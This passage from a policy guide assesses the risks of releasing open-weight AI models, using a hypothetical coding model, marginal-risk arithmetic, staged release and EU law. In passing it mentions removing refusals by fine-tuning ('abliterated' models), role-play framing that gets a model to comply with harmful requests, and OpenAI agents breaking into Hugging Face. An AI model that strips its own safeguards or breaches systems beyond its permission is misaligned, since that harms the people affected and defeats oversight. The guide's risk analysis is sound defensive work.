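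A derivative may not share a flaw found in the base model, because later training can remove it. The company should write a small test for the flaw, such as 50 requests for code that stores passwords, and run it on a sample of derivatives that includes fine-tuned, compressed and merged models. Publishing the test would let other people check the rest. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of derivatives as an unsolved problem, partly because tampering tests are expensive, but a test for one known flaw can be quick.

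### Restrictions that disappear along the way

Rules about use can be lost in the same way as a fix. Suppose the licence of Heron's base model forbids its use in medical devices. The maintainers repeat this rule on Heron's page, but the volunteer publishes the compressed copy with a standard licence that allows any use. A manufacturer that reads only the volunteer's page could put the model into an insulin pump in good faith. Laufer and colleagues found a drift towards more permissive licences on Hugging Face, which makes this kind of mistake plausible.

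The missing rule doesn't change what the model can do, but it was a legal condition and may also have been the manufacturer's only warning that the developer had not tested the model for medical use.

To find a restriction that has been dropped from a derivative, an analyst has to trace the derivative back to its original model and compare the conditions at every step, because no test of the model's behaviour can reveal the omission. If one of the parents is unknown, the analyst should record the restrictions as unknown too. Developers can make it less likely that a restriction is dropped by stating the reason beside it. The next publisher learns more from "Not tested for medical use" than from a clause in a long licence, and the statement remains true whatever licence that publisher chooses.

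### How much testing developers report

Few developers have published tests of this kind. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their open models. Meta reported that it had assessed some severe risks but did not disclose its methods or results. Alibaba reported brief safety tests, apparently without any tampering, and DeepSeek reported none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, but users and regulators cannot rely on those.

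A 2026 RAND review found that only one of 37 model families met all four of the evaluation approaches it treats as proportional. A small project has less reason than a large company to attempt everything. Heron's maintainers cannot match OpenAI's budget, and a specialised coding model may not justify spending that much.

The developers could start with four inexpensive tests. They could try common ways of getting around refusals, then test a copy with the refusals removed, copies fine-tuned on harmless data, and the compressed version they expect laptop users to want. If the copy without refusals were much better than they expected at finding exploitable flaws in programs, they would have a reason to seek outside help with a more expensive test before publishing the weights.

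## Estimating and comparing the risks

The maintainers of the hypothetical coding model Heron have listed more failure pathways than they have time to address. To rank them, they need to estimate how likely each pathway is and how much harm it would cause. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. For a single pathway, that is the probability multiplied by the loss, so a 2% chance of losing $5 million within a year is a risk of $100,000 a year.

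The team has to estimate the risk of every pathway over the same period. A 2% chance each year becomes about an 18% chance over ten years (1 − 0.98^10), and people may still be running copies of Heron by then. The team should also count everyone's losses, because an attack that harms thousands of users might barely harm the two maintainers.

### Six steps for finding the added risk

Some of the harm on the list would happen whether or not the maintainers released Heron. Criminals sent deceptive emails long before chatbots existed. Kapoor and colleagues divide the work of assessing marginal risk, the part that the release adds, into six steps. For scam emails tailored to the recipient, the steps look like this:

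1. Define the threat. Who would send the emails, with what resources, and what would the model do for them?
2. Describe the existing risk. How much do people already lose to such emails?
3. Examine the existing defences. How many of the emails do spam filters already stop?
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Do emails written with an open model get past the filters more often, or cost less, than emails written by hand or with a closed model?
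5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, for example by using the same model to improve the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that criminals would send more scams if writing them took less work.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The study of scam emails described the threat clearly but barely examined how well email services already protect people. The study of disinformation estimated what propagandists would save on writing, but not what they would still spend to spread the text. The study of biological weapons did not compare the model's help with what people can find on the internet.

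Of the seven studies, only the one by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. They found that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they analysed, and that most generated material came from the openly available Stable Diffusion models. The other six analyses were incomplete but could still have reached the right conclusions, and Kapoor and colleagues stress that they are not calling them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also chose the seven studies themselves, so the result does not show how common such gaps are.

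They then applied the steps to two kinds of misuse, as things stood in early 2024. They judged the added risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because once someone had fine-tuned an open model for this, others could make images without the skill needed to use Photoshop.

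The judgement about software flaws needs revisiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, which can help attackers as well as defenders. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so an analyst today knows to check that first.

The six steps cover known kinds of deliberate misuse, but much of Heron's list consists of honest mistakes and attacks on the project itself. The maintainers therefore need a more general way to compare risks with and without the release.

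### A register of four risks

For a single pathway, the comparison is a subtraction:

marginal risk = p1 × L1 − p0 × L0

Here p is the probability that the event happens within a year, and L is the loss if it does. The 1 marks figures with the open release, and the 0 marks those without it. For Heron, "without" means the maintainers would develop the model in private and offer it only through a website. The table is a small risk register with invented figures.

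| Pathway | With the open release | Without it | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor adds malicious code | 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000 | 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000 | $50,000 |
| An attacker replaces the weights file that users download | 0.03 × $3 million = $90,000 | 0 | $90,000 |
| The maintainers publish an untested version | 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000 | 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 | $160,000 |
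| Someone uses Heron in a severe attack | Added probability of 0.00001 to 0.001, loss of $1 billion | (included in the added probability) | $10,000 to $1 million |

Each row differs from the baseline for a different reason. Opening the project to outsiders doubles the probability of malicious code, which is also possible in a private project. Without a release, there is no public weights file to replace, so that risk is zero. Release does not change the probability that the maintainers forget a test, but it makes the mistake more harmful, because they could take a faulty version off their website within hours, while downloaded copies would continue to do damage.

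The first three rows are easy to rank, with the untested version at the top. Severe misuse could rank anywhere, from the smallest of the four risks at the low end of its range to more than six times as large as the untested version at the high end. It is the larger risk of the two once the added probability exceeds 0.00016, which is well inside the range.

Replacing the range with its midpoint would hide the problem. The ordinary average of 0.00001 and 0.001 is 0.000505, which gives a risk of $505,000 and ranks misuse first. The geometric mean, a common choice for ranges that span several powers of ten, is 0.0001, which gives a risk of $100,000 and ranks misuse second. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the register should record the ranking as "unsettled".

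The maintainers can still act on the other rows. A rule that blocks untested files is worth having wherever misuse ranks. They should also show the $1 billion loss beside the expected value, since a society may care more about one disaster than many small losses with the same expected value.

A marginal risk can also be negative. If outsiders who inspect Heron's code find more security holes than malicious contributors add, p1 is smaller than p0 and the open release reduces that risk. If a register has no negative entries, the team may have looked only for harm.

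### Where the probabilities come from

The team can estimate common events from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk without language models, using the frequency of similar past events, case studies and incident reports. Experts in the field then review each scenario. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. Heron's maintainers could run the same kind of test, because a reviewer who accepts false figures can't be relied on to check the real ones.

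*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to specific attacks, such as ransomware against a small business. It estimates the risk first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully. The difference is the marginal risk of AI in general. To find the marginal risk of an open release, an analyst would also have to estimate what the same attackers could do with closed models.

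Severe misuse has no useful record of past cases, so the team has to build the estimate from smaller ones. Suppose that ten groups are capable of the attack, each has a 1% chance of trying it in a given year, 5% of those who try would use Heron, and Heron would raise their chance of success by two percentage points:

10 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 in either direction, so wide ranges are normal for rare events. Tests of a tampered copy would improve only the last figure, because they measure how much Heron adds to an attacker's abilities, not how many attackers there are.

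### Multiplying scores from one to five

To avoid such calculations, many organisations score likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies scores of this kind to AI benchmarks and explains that assessors base them on the available evidence, expert judgement and professional experience. The method is quick and does not require assessors to claim an exact probability.

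But the scores are ordinal, which means that they give an order without giving distances. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as if they were real quantities. Suppose that Heron's team uses these levels:

| Score | Likelihood within a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.001 | Up to $10,000 |
| 2 | Up to 0.01 | Up to $100,000 |
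| 3 | Up to 0.1 | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Up to 0.5 | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Above 0.5 | Above $10 million |

With the figures for the open release, malicious code and the replaced weights file each score 3 × 4 = 12, and the untested version scores 4 × 3 = 12. The three tie, although the expected loss from the untested version is about twice that of either of the others. Severe misuse scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks last across its whole estimated range, which hides the uncertainty in the ranking, since it may be the largest risk in the register.

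The top severity level treats a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion as equal. The numbers assigned to the levels are also arbitrary. An ordinal scale requires only that each number be larger than the one before, so the team could just as well call the top severity level 20. Misuse would then score 1 × 20 = 20 and move from last place to first, with no new evidence about Heron.

If each level stood for ten times the one below it, the team should add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding exponents is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Even then, a score cannot show that an estimate spans two levels. A team can reasonably use scores to choose which of 50 pathways need a closer look, as long as it also looks closely at every pathway with a severity of 5, whatever its combined score.

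### Choosing what to compare with

The register compares an open Heron with a Heron on a website. Other comparisons can change the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists baselines that developers could use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's previous model.

Suppose that the yearly probability of a severe attack is 0.0010 in a world without modern AI, 0.0015 with the models already available, and 0.0016 once the maintainers release Heron. The added probability is 0.0006 compared with the world without modern AI, an expected loss of $600,000 a year, but only 0.0001 compared with the current world, or $100,000 a year. Severe misuse would rank at the top of the register under the first comparison and below the untested version under the second.

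The smaller figure is the right one for judging what releasing Heron would change, because the other models will exist either way. The larger one helps in judging whether society should tolerate the total risk that AI has added. A report that gives only one figure should name its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews the safety policies of major developers and finds that they do not consistently name the baseline.

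Percentages cause a similar confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill many more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks kill far more people to begin with. In the Heron example, the release raises the probability of an attack by about 7%, which is hard to interpret without knowing that the current probability is 0.0015.

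A competitor's model is an especially problematic baseline. GovAI reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. This reasoning works for a single company at a given moment, because an attacker could use the rival's model anyway. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if the baseline also includes models that companies expect from their rivals, each company may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

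### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers of open models often compare them with the best closed models. Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open model matching it. If a closed model first reaches a score in January and an open model first matches it in July, the lag is six months.

| Source | Estimated lag | Basis |
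|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | 6 to 12 months | Research from 2024 and 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Less than a year | Data from 2025 on prominent benchmarks |
| Mozilla | About four months | Estimate from September 2026 |

The estimates are consistent with a shrinking lag, but they come from different methods, so the table alone cannot show how fast it has shrunk. The lag in general ability may also differ from the lag in a particular dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on an index that combines 39 benchmarks, and a model could be a year behind on average but almost level in one subject. Zhang cites a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting on which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Heron's maintainers should therefore look for the lag in finding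 software flaws rather than in general ability.

An open model released soon after a similarly capable closed model may add little risk if attackers can already get the same help from the closed one. But the closed model's provider can block accounts and filter requests, so the open model could increase risk by being the first that attackers can use without these restrictions. Risk assessments should compare what attackers can get from each model in practice, accounting for their chance of getting past the closed model's safeguards.

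The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of flaw, and hospitals need six months to protect their systems against it. With a lag of twelve months, they finish six months before attackers have an open model that can find the flaw too. With a lag of four months, they are exposed for two months. The release is riskier in the second case, although the open model is no more capable.

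Tse and colleagues use the gap between an open model and the closed frontier to decide how much testing a release needs. Models that exceed the frontier get the most intensive evaluation, and models well below it get a lighter one. This saves effort, but because the frontier moves, a model well below it in two years may be more dangerous than any available today. A rule based only on the gap would still give that model the lightest evaluation.

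### When small increases add up

The same problem affects marginal risk in general. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 5% over the level before. The result is

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Risk can grow by 63% even if nobody ever approves an increase of more than 5% at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the previous one.

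The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and criticizes the concept as a way to justify unacceptable risks. One commenter objects that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should still be a large part of the total. A reply gives a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the harm. The probability that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2%. Without any one of them, it would be 1 − 0.2^2 = 96%, so each developer could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the total risk.

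The example is extreme, and the 63% depends on its assumptions. If each release added 5% of the original risk instead of 5% of the current risk, the total increase would be 50%. If the second model only repeated help that the first already gave, it might add no risk. The criticism shows that small increases can add up to a large one, but a team still has to find out whether they do.

In defence of marginal risk, GovAI considers it a sensible approach in general and notes that it is usually easier to measure than total risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about replacing an existing process with an AI system. Because the true outcomes are often delayed or unknowable, an organisation may be unable to calculate the risk of either the process or the system but can still compare the two. These are good reasons to compare risks, but they do not require changing the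 baseline with every release.

Another reply is that defences improve as well. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even while models become more capable. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 5%, the risk after ten rounds is about 2.5% lower than at the start ((1.05 × 0.95)^10 ≈ 0.975). Whether defences keep up is a question of fact, so a developer who relies on this reply should show that the defences exist and work.

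Older industries have ways to prevent risk from building up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may pose no more risk than existing ones. Other industries set absolute limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

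AI developers cannot yet calculate comparable figures with much confidence, and most set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than the harm it might cause. But they could still use a fixed baseline. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes static historical standards, set at a specific date, as an alternative to marginal comparisons. A developer could use both by measuring each release against the previous one and compounding the increases since that date. With a limit of 20% above the original level, three increases of 5% would be allowed (1.05^3 ≈ 1.16), but a fourth would exceed the limit (1.05^4 ≈ 1.22).

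Limiting how much each developer can raise a risk does not limit the total increase. If ten developers each raised the same risk by the full 20% allowed, it would grow more than sixfold (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). Somebody would have to track the total across developers, and no single developer has the information or authority to do that.

### Weighing risk against society's defences

Tse and colleagues try to include defences in the estimate from the start. They judge an open release along four dimensions. The table adds what Heron's maintainers could measure for each.

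| Dimension | What it covers | What the maintainers could measure | What they would have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model and under what rules | Public derivatives and known products | Private uses |
| Threat source | Attackers, human mistakes and faults in the model | The skill and equipment that misuse requires | How many people would try |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards | Test scores after tampering | What a better-funded team could add |
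| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands harm and recovers | How quickly users install security fixes | Whether defences would hold in a real attack |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk the release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. Tse and colleagues consider a threshold crossed when the first three together "outpace" resilience. They recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four instead of a separate test for each. This makes sense because a moderately capable model may be acceptable where defences are strong but not where they are weak, and a test of capability alone would not account for that difference.

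The disadvantage is that the four dimensions have no common unit. Nobody can subtract a measure of resilience from a test score, so applying the term "outpace" requires judgement, and two careful panels could disagree about the same model. A developer could find out how much this matters by asking two panels to judge the same releases independently.

Capability is the easiest of the four to measure, and resilience is probably the hardest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. It includes a survey of 409 people in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but this recorded perceptions and did not test any defences. Resilience is also hard to measure because sectors depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly,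 but flights remained delayed because employees could not get to work by road or rail. An assessment of the airports alone would have been too optimistic. Work on better measures has begun. For example, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a 2025 framework for assessing societal capacity.

The four dimensions can also lead assessors to count the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should have a lower capability threshold than a closed one, partly because more people can modify it. They also want developers to assess how capable someone could make a model by modifying it. If Heron's maintainers use the score of a tampered copy and also lower the threshold because Heron is easy to tamper with, they count the risk of tampering twice. They should record whether a threshold applies to the model as released or to the worst version they could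 make from it.

Tse and colleagues point out that the same capability can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, depending on how resilient each is. The provider of a closed model could therefore offer it only in some countries, but Heron's maintainers could not. A risk estimate based on their own country's defences would be too low if attackers used Heron against hospitals in a country with weaker defences.

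## Deciding whether and how to release

Heron's maintainers now have estimates for their main risks. To decide whether to publish the weights, they also need a limit on the residual risk they will accept, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. They can then ask which forms of release would stay within that limit.

### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, each with its own decision.

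| Zone | What it means for an open model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The residual risk is broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publish the weights with documentation and follow the feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms add safeguards | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

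The yellow zone is the hardest for open weights. The provider of a closed yellow model can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, and monitor where people use it. These measures depend on controlling access, so they stop working once anyone can download the weights. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and attackers can often remove those cheaply.

Suppose severe misuse of Heron without any safeguards would cause an expected loss of $20,000 to $1 million a year, and the maintainers accept at most $100,000. On a website where account checks and filters stop 90% of misuse, the range falls to between $2,000 and $100,000, which is within the limit. If the maintainers publish the weights, attackers can remove every safeguard and the original range applies. The limit lies inside that range, so the downloadable model is rated yellow even though the website version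 is acceptable.

Tse and colleagues list staged release among the options for a yellow model. But staged release often ends with public weights, which removes the extra safeguards. Publishing the weights makes sense only if something has changed since the first stage, such as a better estimate of the risk or stronger defences, because otherwise staging only postpones the risk.

### What would have stopped Inkling?

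On 15 July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and sound. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- The company tested the model's knowledge and practical ability in weapons-related subjects and cyberattacks, its response to openly harmful requests, and its handling of harmful prompts paired with similar harmless ones in 17 languages.
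- Four outside organisations tested it before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
- A fine-tuning study estimated the worst the model could do after tampering.

The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It had also considered whether the model's ability to accept images and sound, or how easily it can be customized, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

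By this reasoning, the release should have been stopped if a tampered version of Inkling clearly beat existing open models in a dangerous field, or made the help those models already give much easier to get. But the company did not say how large a difference would have counted. Two weeks after the release, it said it still planned to publish its stop conditions, the results that would halt a release. The company also described the dangerous-capability results without giving figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Inkling passed easily or narrowly.

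The safety scores in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concern refusals. On a test called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial requests and 95.9% on harmless ones. The closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% and 55.1%, which suggests that it also refuses many harmless requests. These scores help a business choose a model, but they are of little use in judging a release that lets attackers remove the refusals. According to the card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and application developers should add their own filters.

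### What would have stopped GLM-5.3?

Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the three-zone framework, faced a harder release decision a month later with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.AI tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, only those two did better than GLM-5.3.

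Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released the weights after an evaluation with vetted security partners.

Accounts differ on who had access first. Tse and colleagues say the partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.AI offered it more widely. SemiAnalysis, which wrote before the weights were public, says access began through Z.AI's API and its subscription for programmers. If paying customers received the model at the same time as the partners, the partners could not have had a head start on attackers.

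The delay helped defenders somewhat. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But someone has to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix, which can easily take longer than two weeks.

It is unclear what evidence would have stopped this release. Z.AI announced the two-week timetable when it announced the delay, which suggests it expected to publish whatever the partners found. The framework cites the release as good practice but does not name a finding that would have kept the weights private. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this citation is a developer's favourable view of its own decision. The framework's own standard calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when a model exceeds the closed frontier. An independent report on what the partners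 tested would make the case for the release much stronger.

Stopping the release would also have achieved less than it might seem. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a well-resourced team with the right data and expertise could have attempted similar training, though the release made that work unnecessary.

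### Planning the stages

A developer can use each stage of a release to answer a question about the model, but each stage also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. The table adapts the stages described by Thinking Machines Lab and adds what the developer could still take back at each one.

| Who has access | What the developer can learn | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
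| Selected defenders, through a service | Which flaws the model finds in their systems | All access |
| Vetted users who fine-tune it on the developer's servers | How much training adds to its dangerous abilities | All access |
| The public, through a monitored service | How people try to misuse it | All access |
| Approved researchers who download the weights | How its internal safeguards fail | Future downloads only |
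| Anyone who downloads the weights | What appears in public reports and derivatives | Future downloads from its own page only |

Thinking Machines Lab stresses that the stages need not end in publication, and that a model the developer holds back today may become safe to release as defences improve. The stages also have to move quickly enough for defenders to learn something useful before other models catch up.

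The fourth stage is riskier than it looks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest modelling it on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. But one leaked copy of a model is enough to end the staged release. If 50 research groups each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

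A developer unwilling to publish a model in full should therefore let researchers study it on the developer's own servers. Özcan and colleagues also describe such isolated environments, where researchers can experiment without receiving the weights.

Heron's maintainers should write down their stop conditions before they see any results, because a team that has already announced a release date will find reasons to keep it. For example, they could commit to holding back the weights if a copy without refusals solves at least 15 more of 100 attack exercises than the best model anyone could download on 1 January 2026. This condition specifies the version to test, the size of the difference and a fixed baseline. A gap of five exercises could easily be due to chance. Someone outside the project should decide whether the result meets the condition.

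### Dividing the controls

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) says responsibility for open models should be spread across the value chain (the organisations and people through whom a model reaches its users). It names four roles, which the table applies to Heron.

| Role | Who it is in Heron's case | What they can do | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
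| Model provider | The company behind the base model | Filter the training data, test tampered copies, choose the form of release | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Model adapter | Heron's maintainers and the volunteer who compresses it | Repeat the safety tests, pass on warnings, sign their own files | Other people's derivatives |
| Hosting service | The hub | Scan files, restrict downloads, remove harmful derivatives | Files on other platforms and private computers |
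| Application developer | A company that builds a coding assistant on Heron | Filter answers, check accounts, limit access to tools | Other applications |

Towards the volunteer, Heron's maintainers also have a provider's duties.

Blocking some pathways to harm requires several of these parties to act. Partnership on AI notes that a provider can help prevent sexual images of real people by sourcing its training data responsibly. A hub can delete a model made to produce such images, and a website can refuse to offer it. Each of these steps can make the images harder to produce, but none can prevent them alone. Correcting a flaw in every derivative model likewise requires both the provider and the people who adapted the model to act.

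Nobody in the chain controls a person who fine-tunes Heron on a private computer and never publishes the result. Only measures taken before release, such as filtering the training data, or defences outside the chain, such as better-protected hospitals, can limit any harm that person causes.

Even visible derivatives can stay online. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose weights someone has edited to remove refusals. There are probably fewer separate modifications than that, since people also republish and compress these models. Researchers use them too, so a hub that deleted them all would hinder some legitimate work.

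### Duties under European law

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act exempts some open models from part of these duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A research-only licence is not enough. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

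| Duty | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities and downstream developers | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. The Code is voluntary. The Act itself requires testing and incident reports for open models with systemic risk, although Tse and colleagues write that the Code "requires" them. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

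Someone who modifies a model can become a provider under the Act if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use one-third of the original training computation as an indicative threshold. Heron's fine-tuning would fall far below that, so its maintainers would probably not take on a provider's duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of the other rules apply from 11 December 2027, including those for open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. Stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate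 with the authorities and report flaws and incidents to the extent that they are involved, but they do not face fines.

Heron's maintainers are two private individuals, so they are not a steward, but a foundation that took over the project could be one. The Act defines software as computer code, so it clearly applies to code that loads a model but less clearly to a file of weights.

### The dispute over restrictions

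Governments can also restrict open releases directly. In July 2026, the US government was considering action against open models after the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched leading American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, published a letter opposing a ban. Microsoft says more than 270 had signed when the list closed.

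Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights widen access, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that open models carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control or easily trace modified copies. But it says attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

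Anthropic did not sign. In the company's published reply, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that it has never asked for a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

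Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. The letter's position has better support in cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards of leading closed models blocked requests to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites this as proof that defenders need open models. The incident shows that defenders need models that will help them, but a closed provider could also meet that need by giving vetted defenders less restricted access. One case doesn't show whether openness favours defenders overall, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

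Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models. Their arguments still need to be judged on the merits. The two sides also agree on more than it seems, since neither wants a general ban.

The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence before release. Waiting for harm avoids rules based on exaggerated fears, but if the harm turns out to be severe, developers cannot recall an openly released model. Testing first reduces that danger, although a test can miss a dangerous ability or delay a harmless model. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.

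Two years earlier, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a position between these two. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it depends on officials recognising a dangerous model before its weights are public, because monitoring downloads afterwards would come too late.

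Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a model becomes more open as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could remain freely available, while only vetted researchers would get the more dangerous ones. The proposal avoids applying a single rule to both small and frontier models, but someone has to set the thresholds and persuade developers to follow them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

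### When to repeat the analysis

A release decision depends on conditions that can change after publication, even if the files stay the same. Besides retesting Heron whenever they change it, the maintainers could agree in advance which other events would reopen part of their analysis:

- If they move from a website to a download, they decide again which zone Heron belongs in, because the safeguards are different.
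- If someone publishes a better way to tamper with models or a program that makes Heron far more capable, they repeat the worst-case tests.
- If a compressed version runs on ordinary laptops, they reconsider who could misuse it.
- If a defence they counted on fails, they estimate the loss again without it.
- If a derivative becomes popular in a field they never considered, such as medicine, they look for new failure pathways.

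They should also schedule regular reviews, perhaps every six months, because gradual changes may never trigger any of these rules. Tse and colleagues recommend checking periodically whether the combined trend in capabilities warrants a different threshold.

The maintainers will rarely see misuse directly. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as public derivatives of the model, warnings shared between organisations, and misuse that providers of similar closed models have detected. For example, if a closed provider finds criminals using its model to attack hospital software, Heron's maintainers can test whether a tampered-with version of Heron could be used in the same way.

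### When a released model turns out to be dangerous

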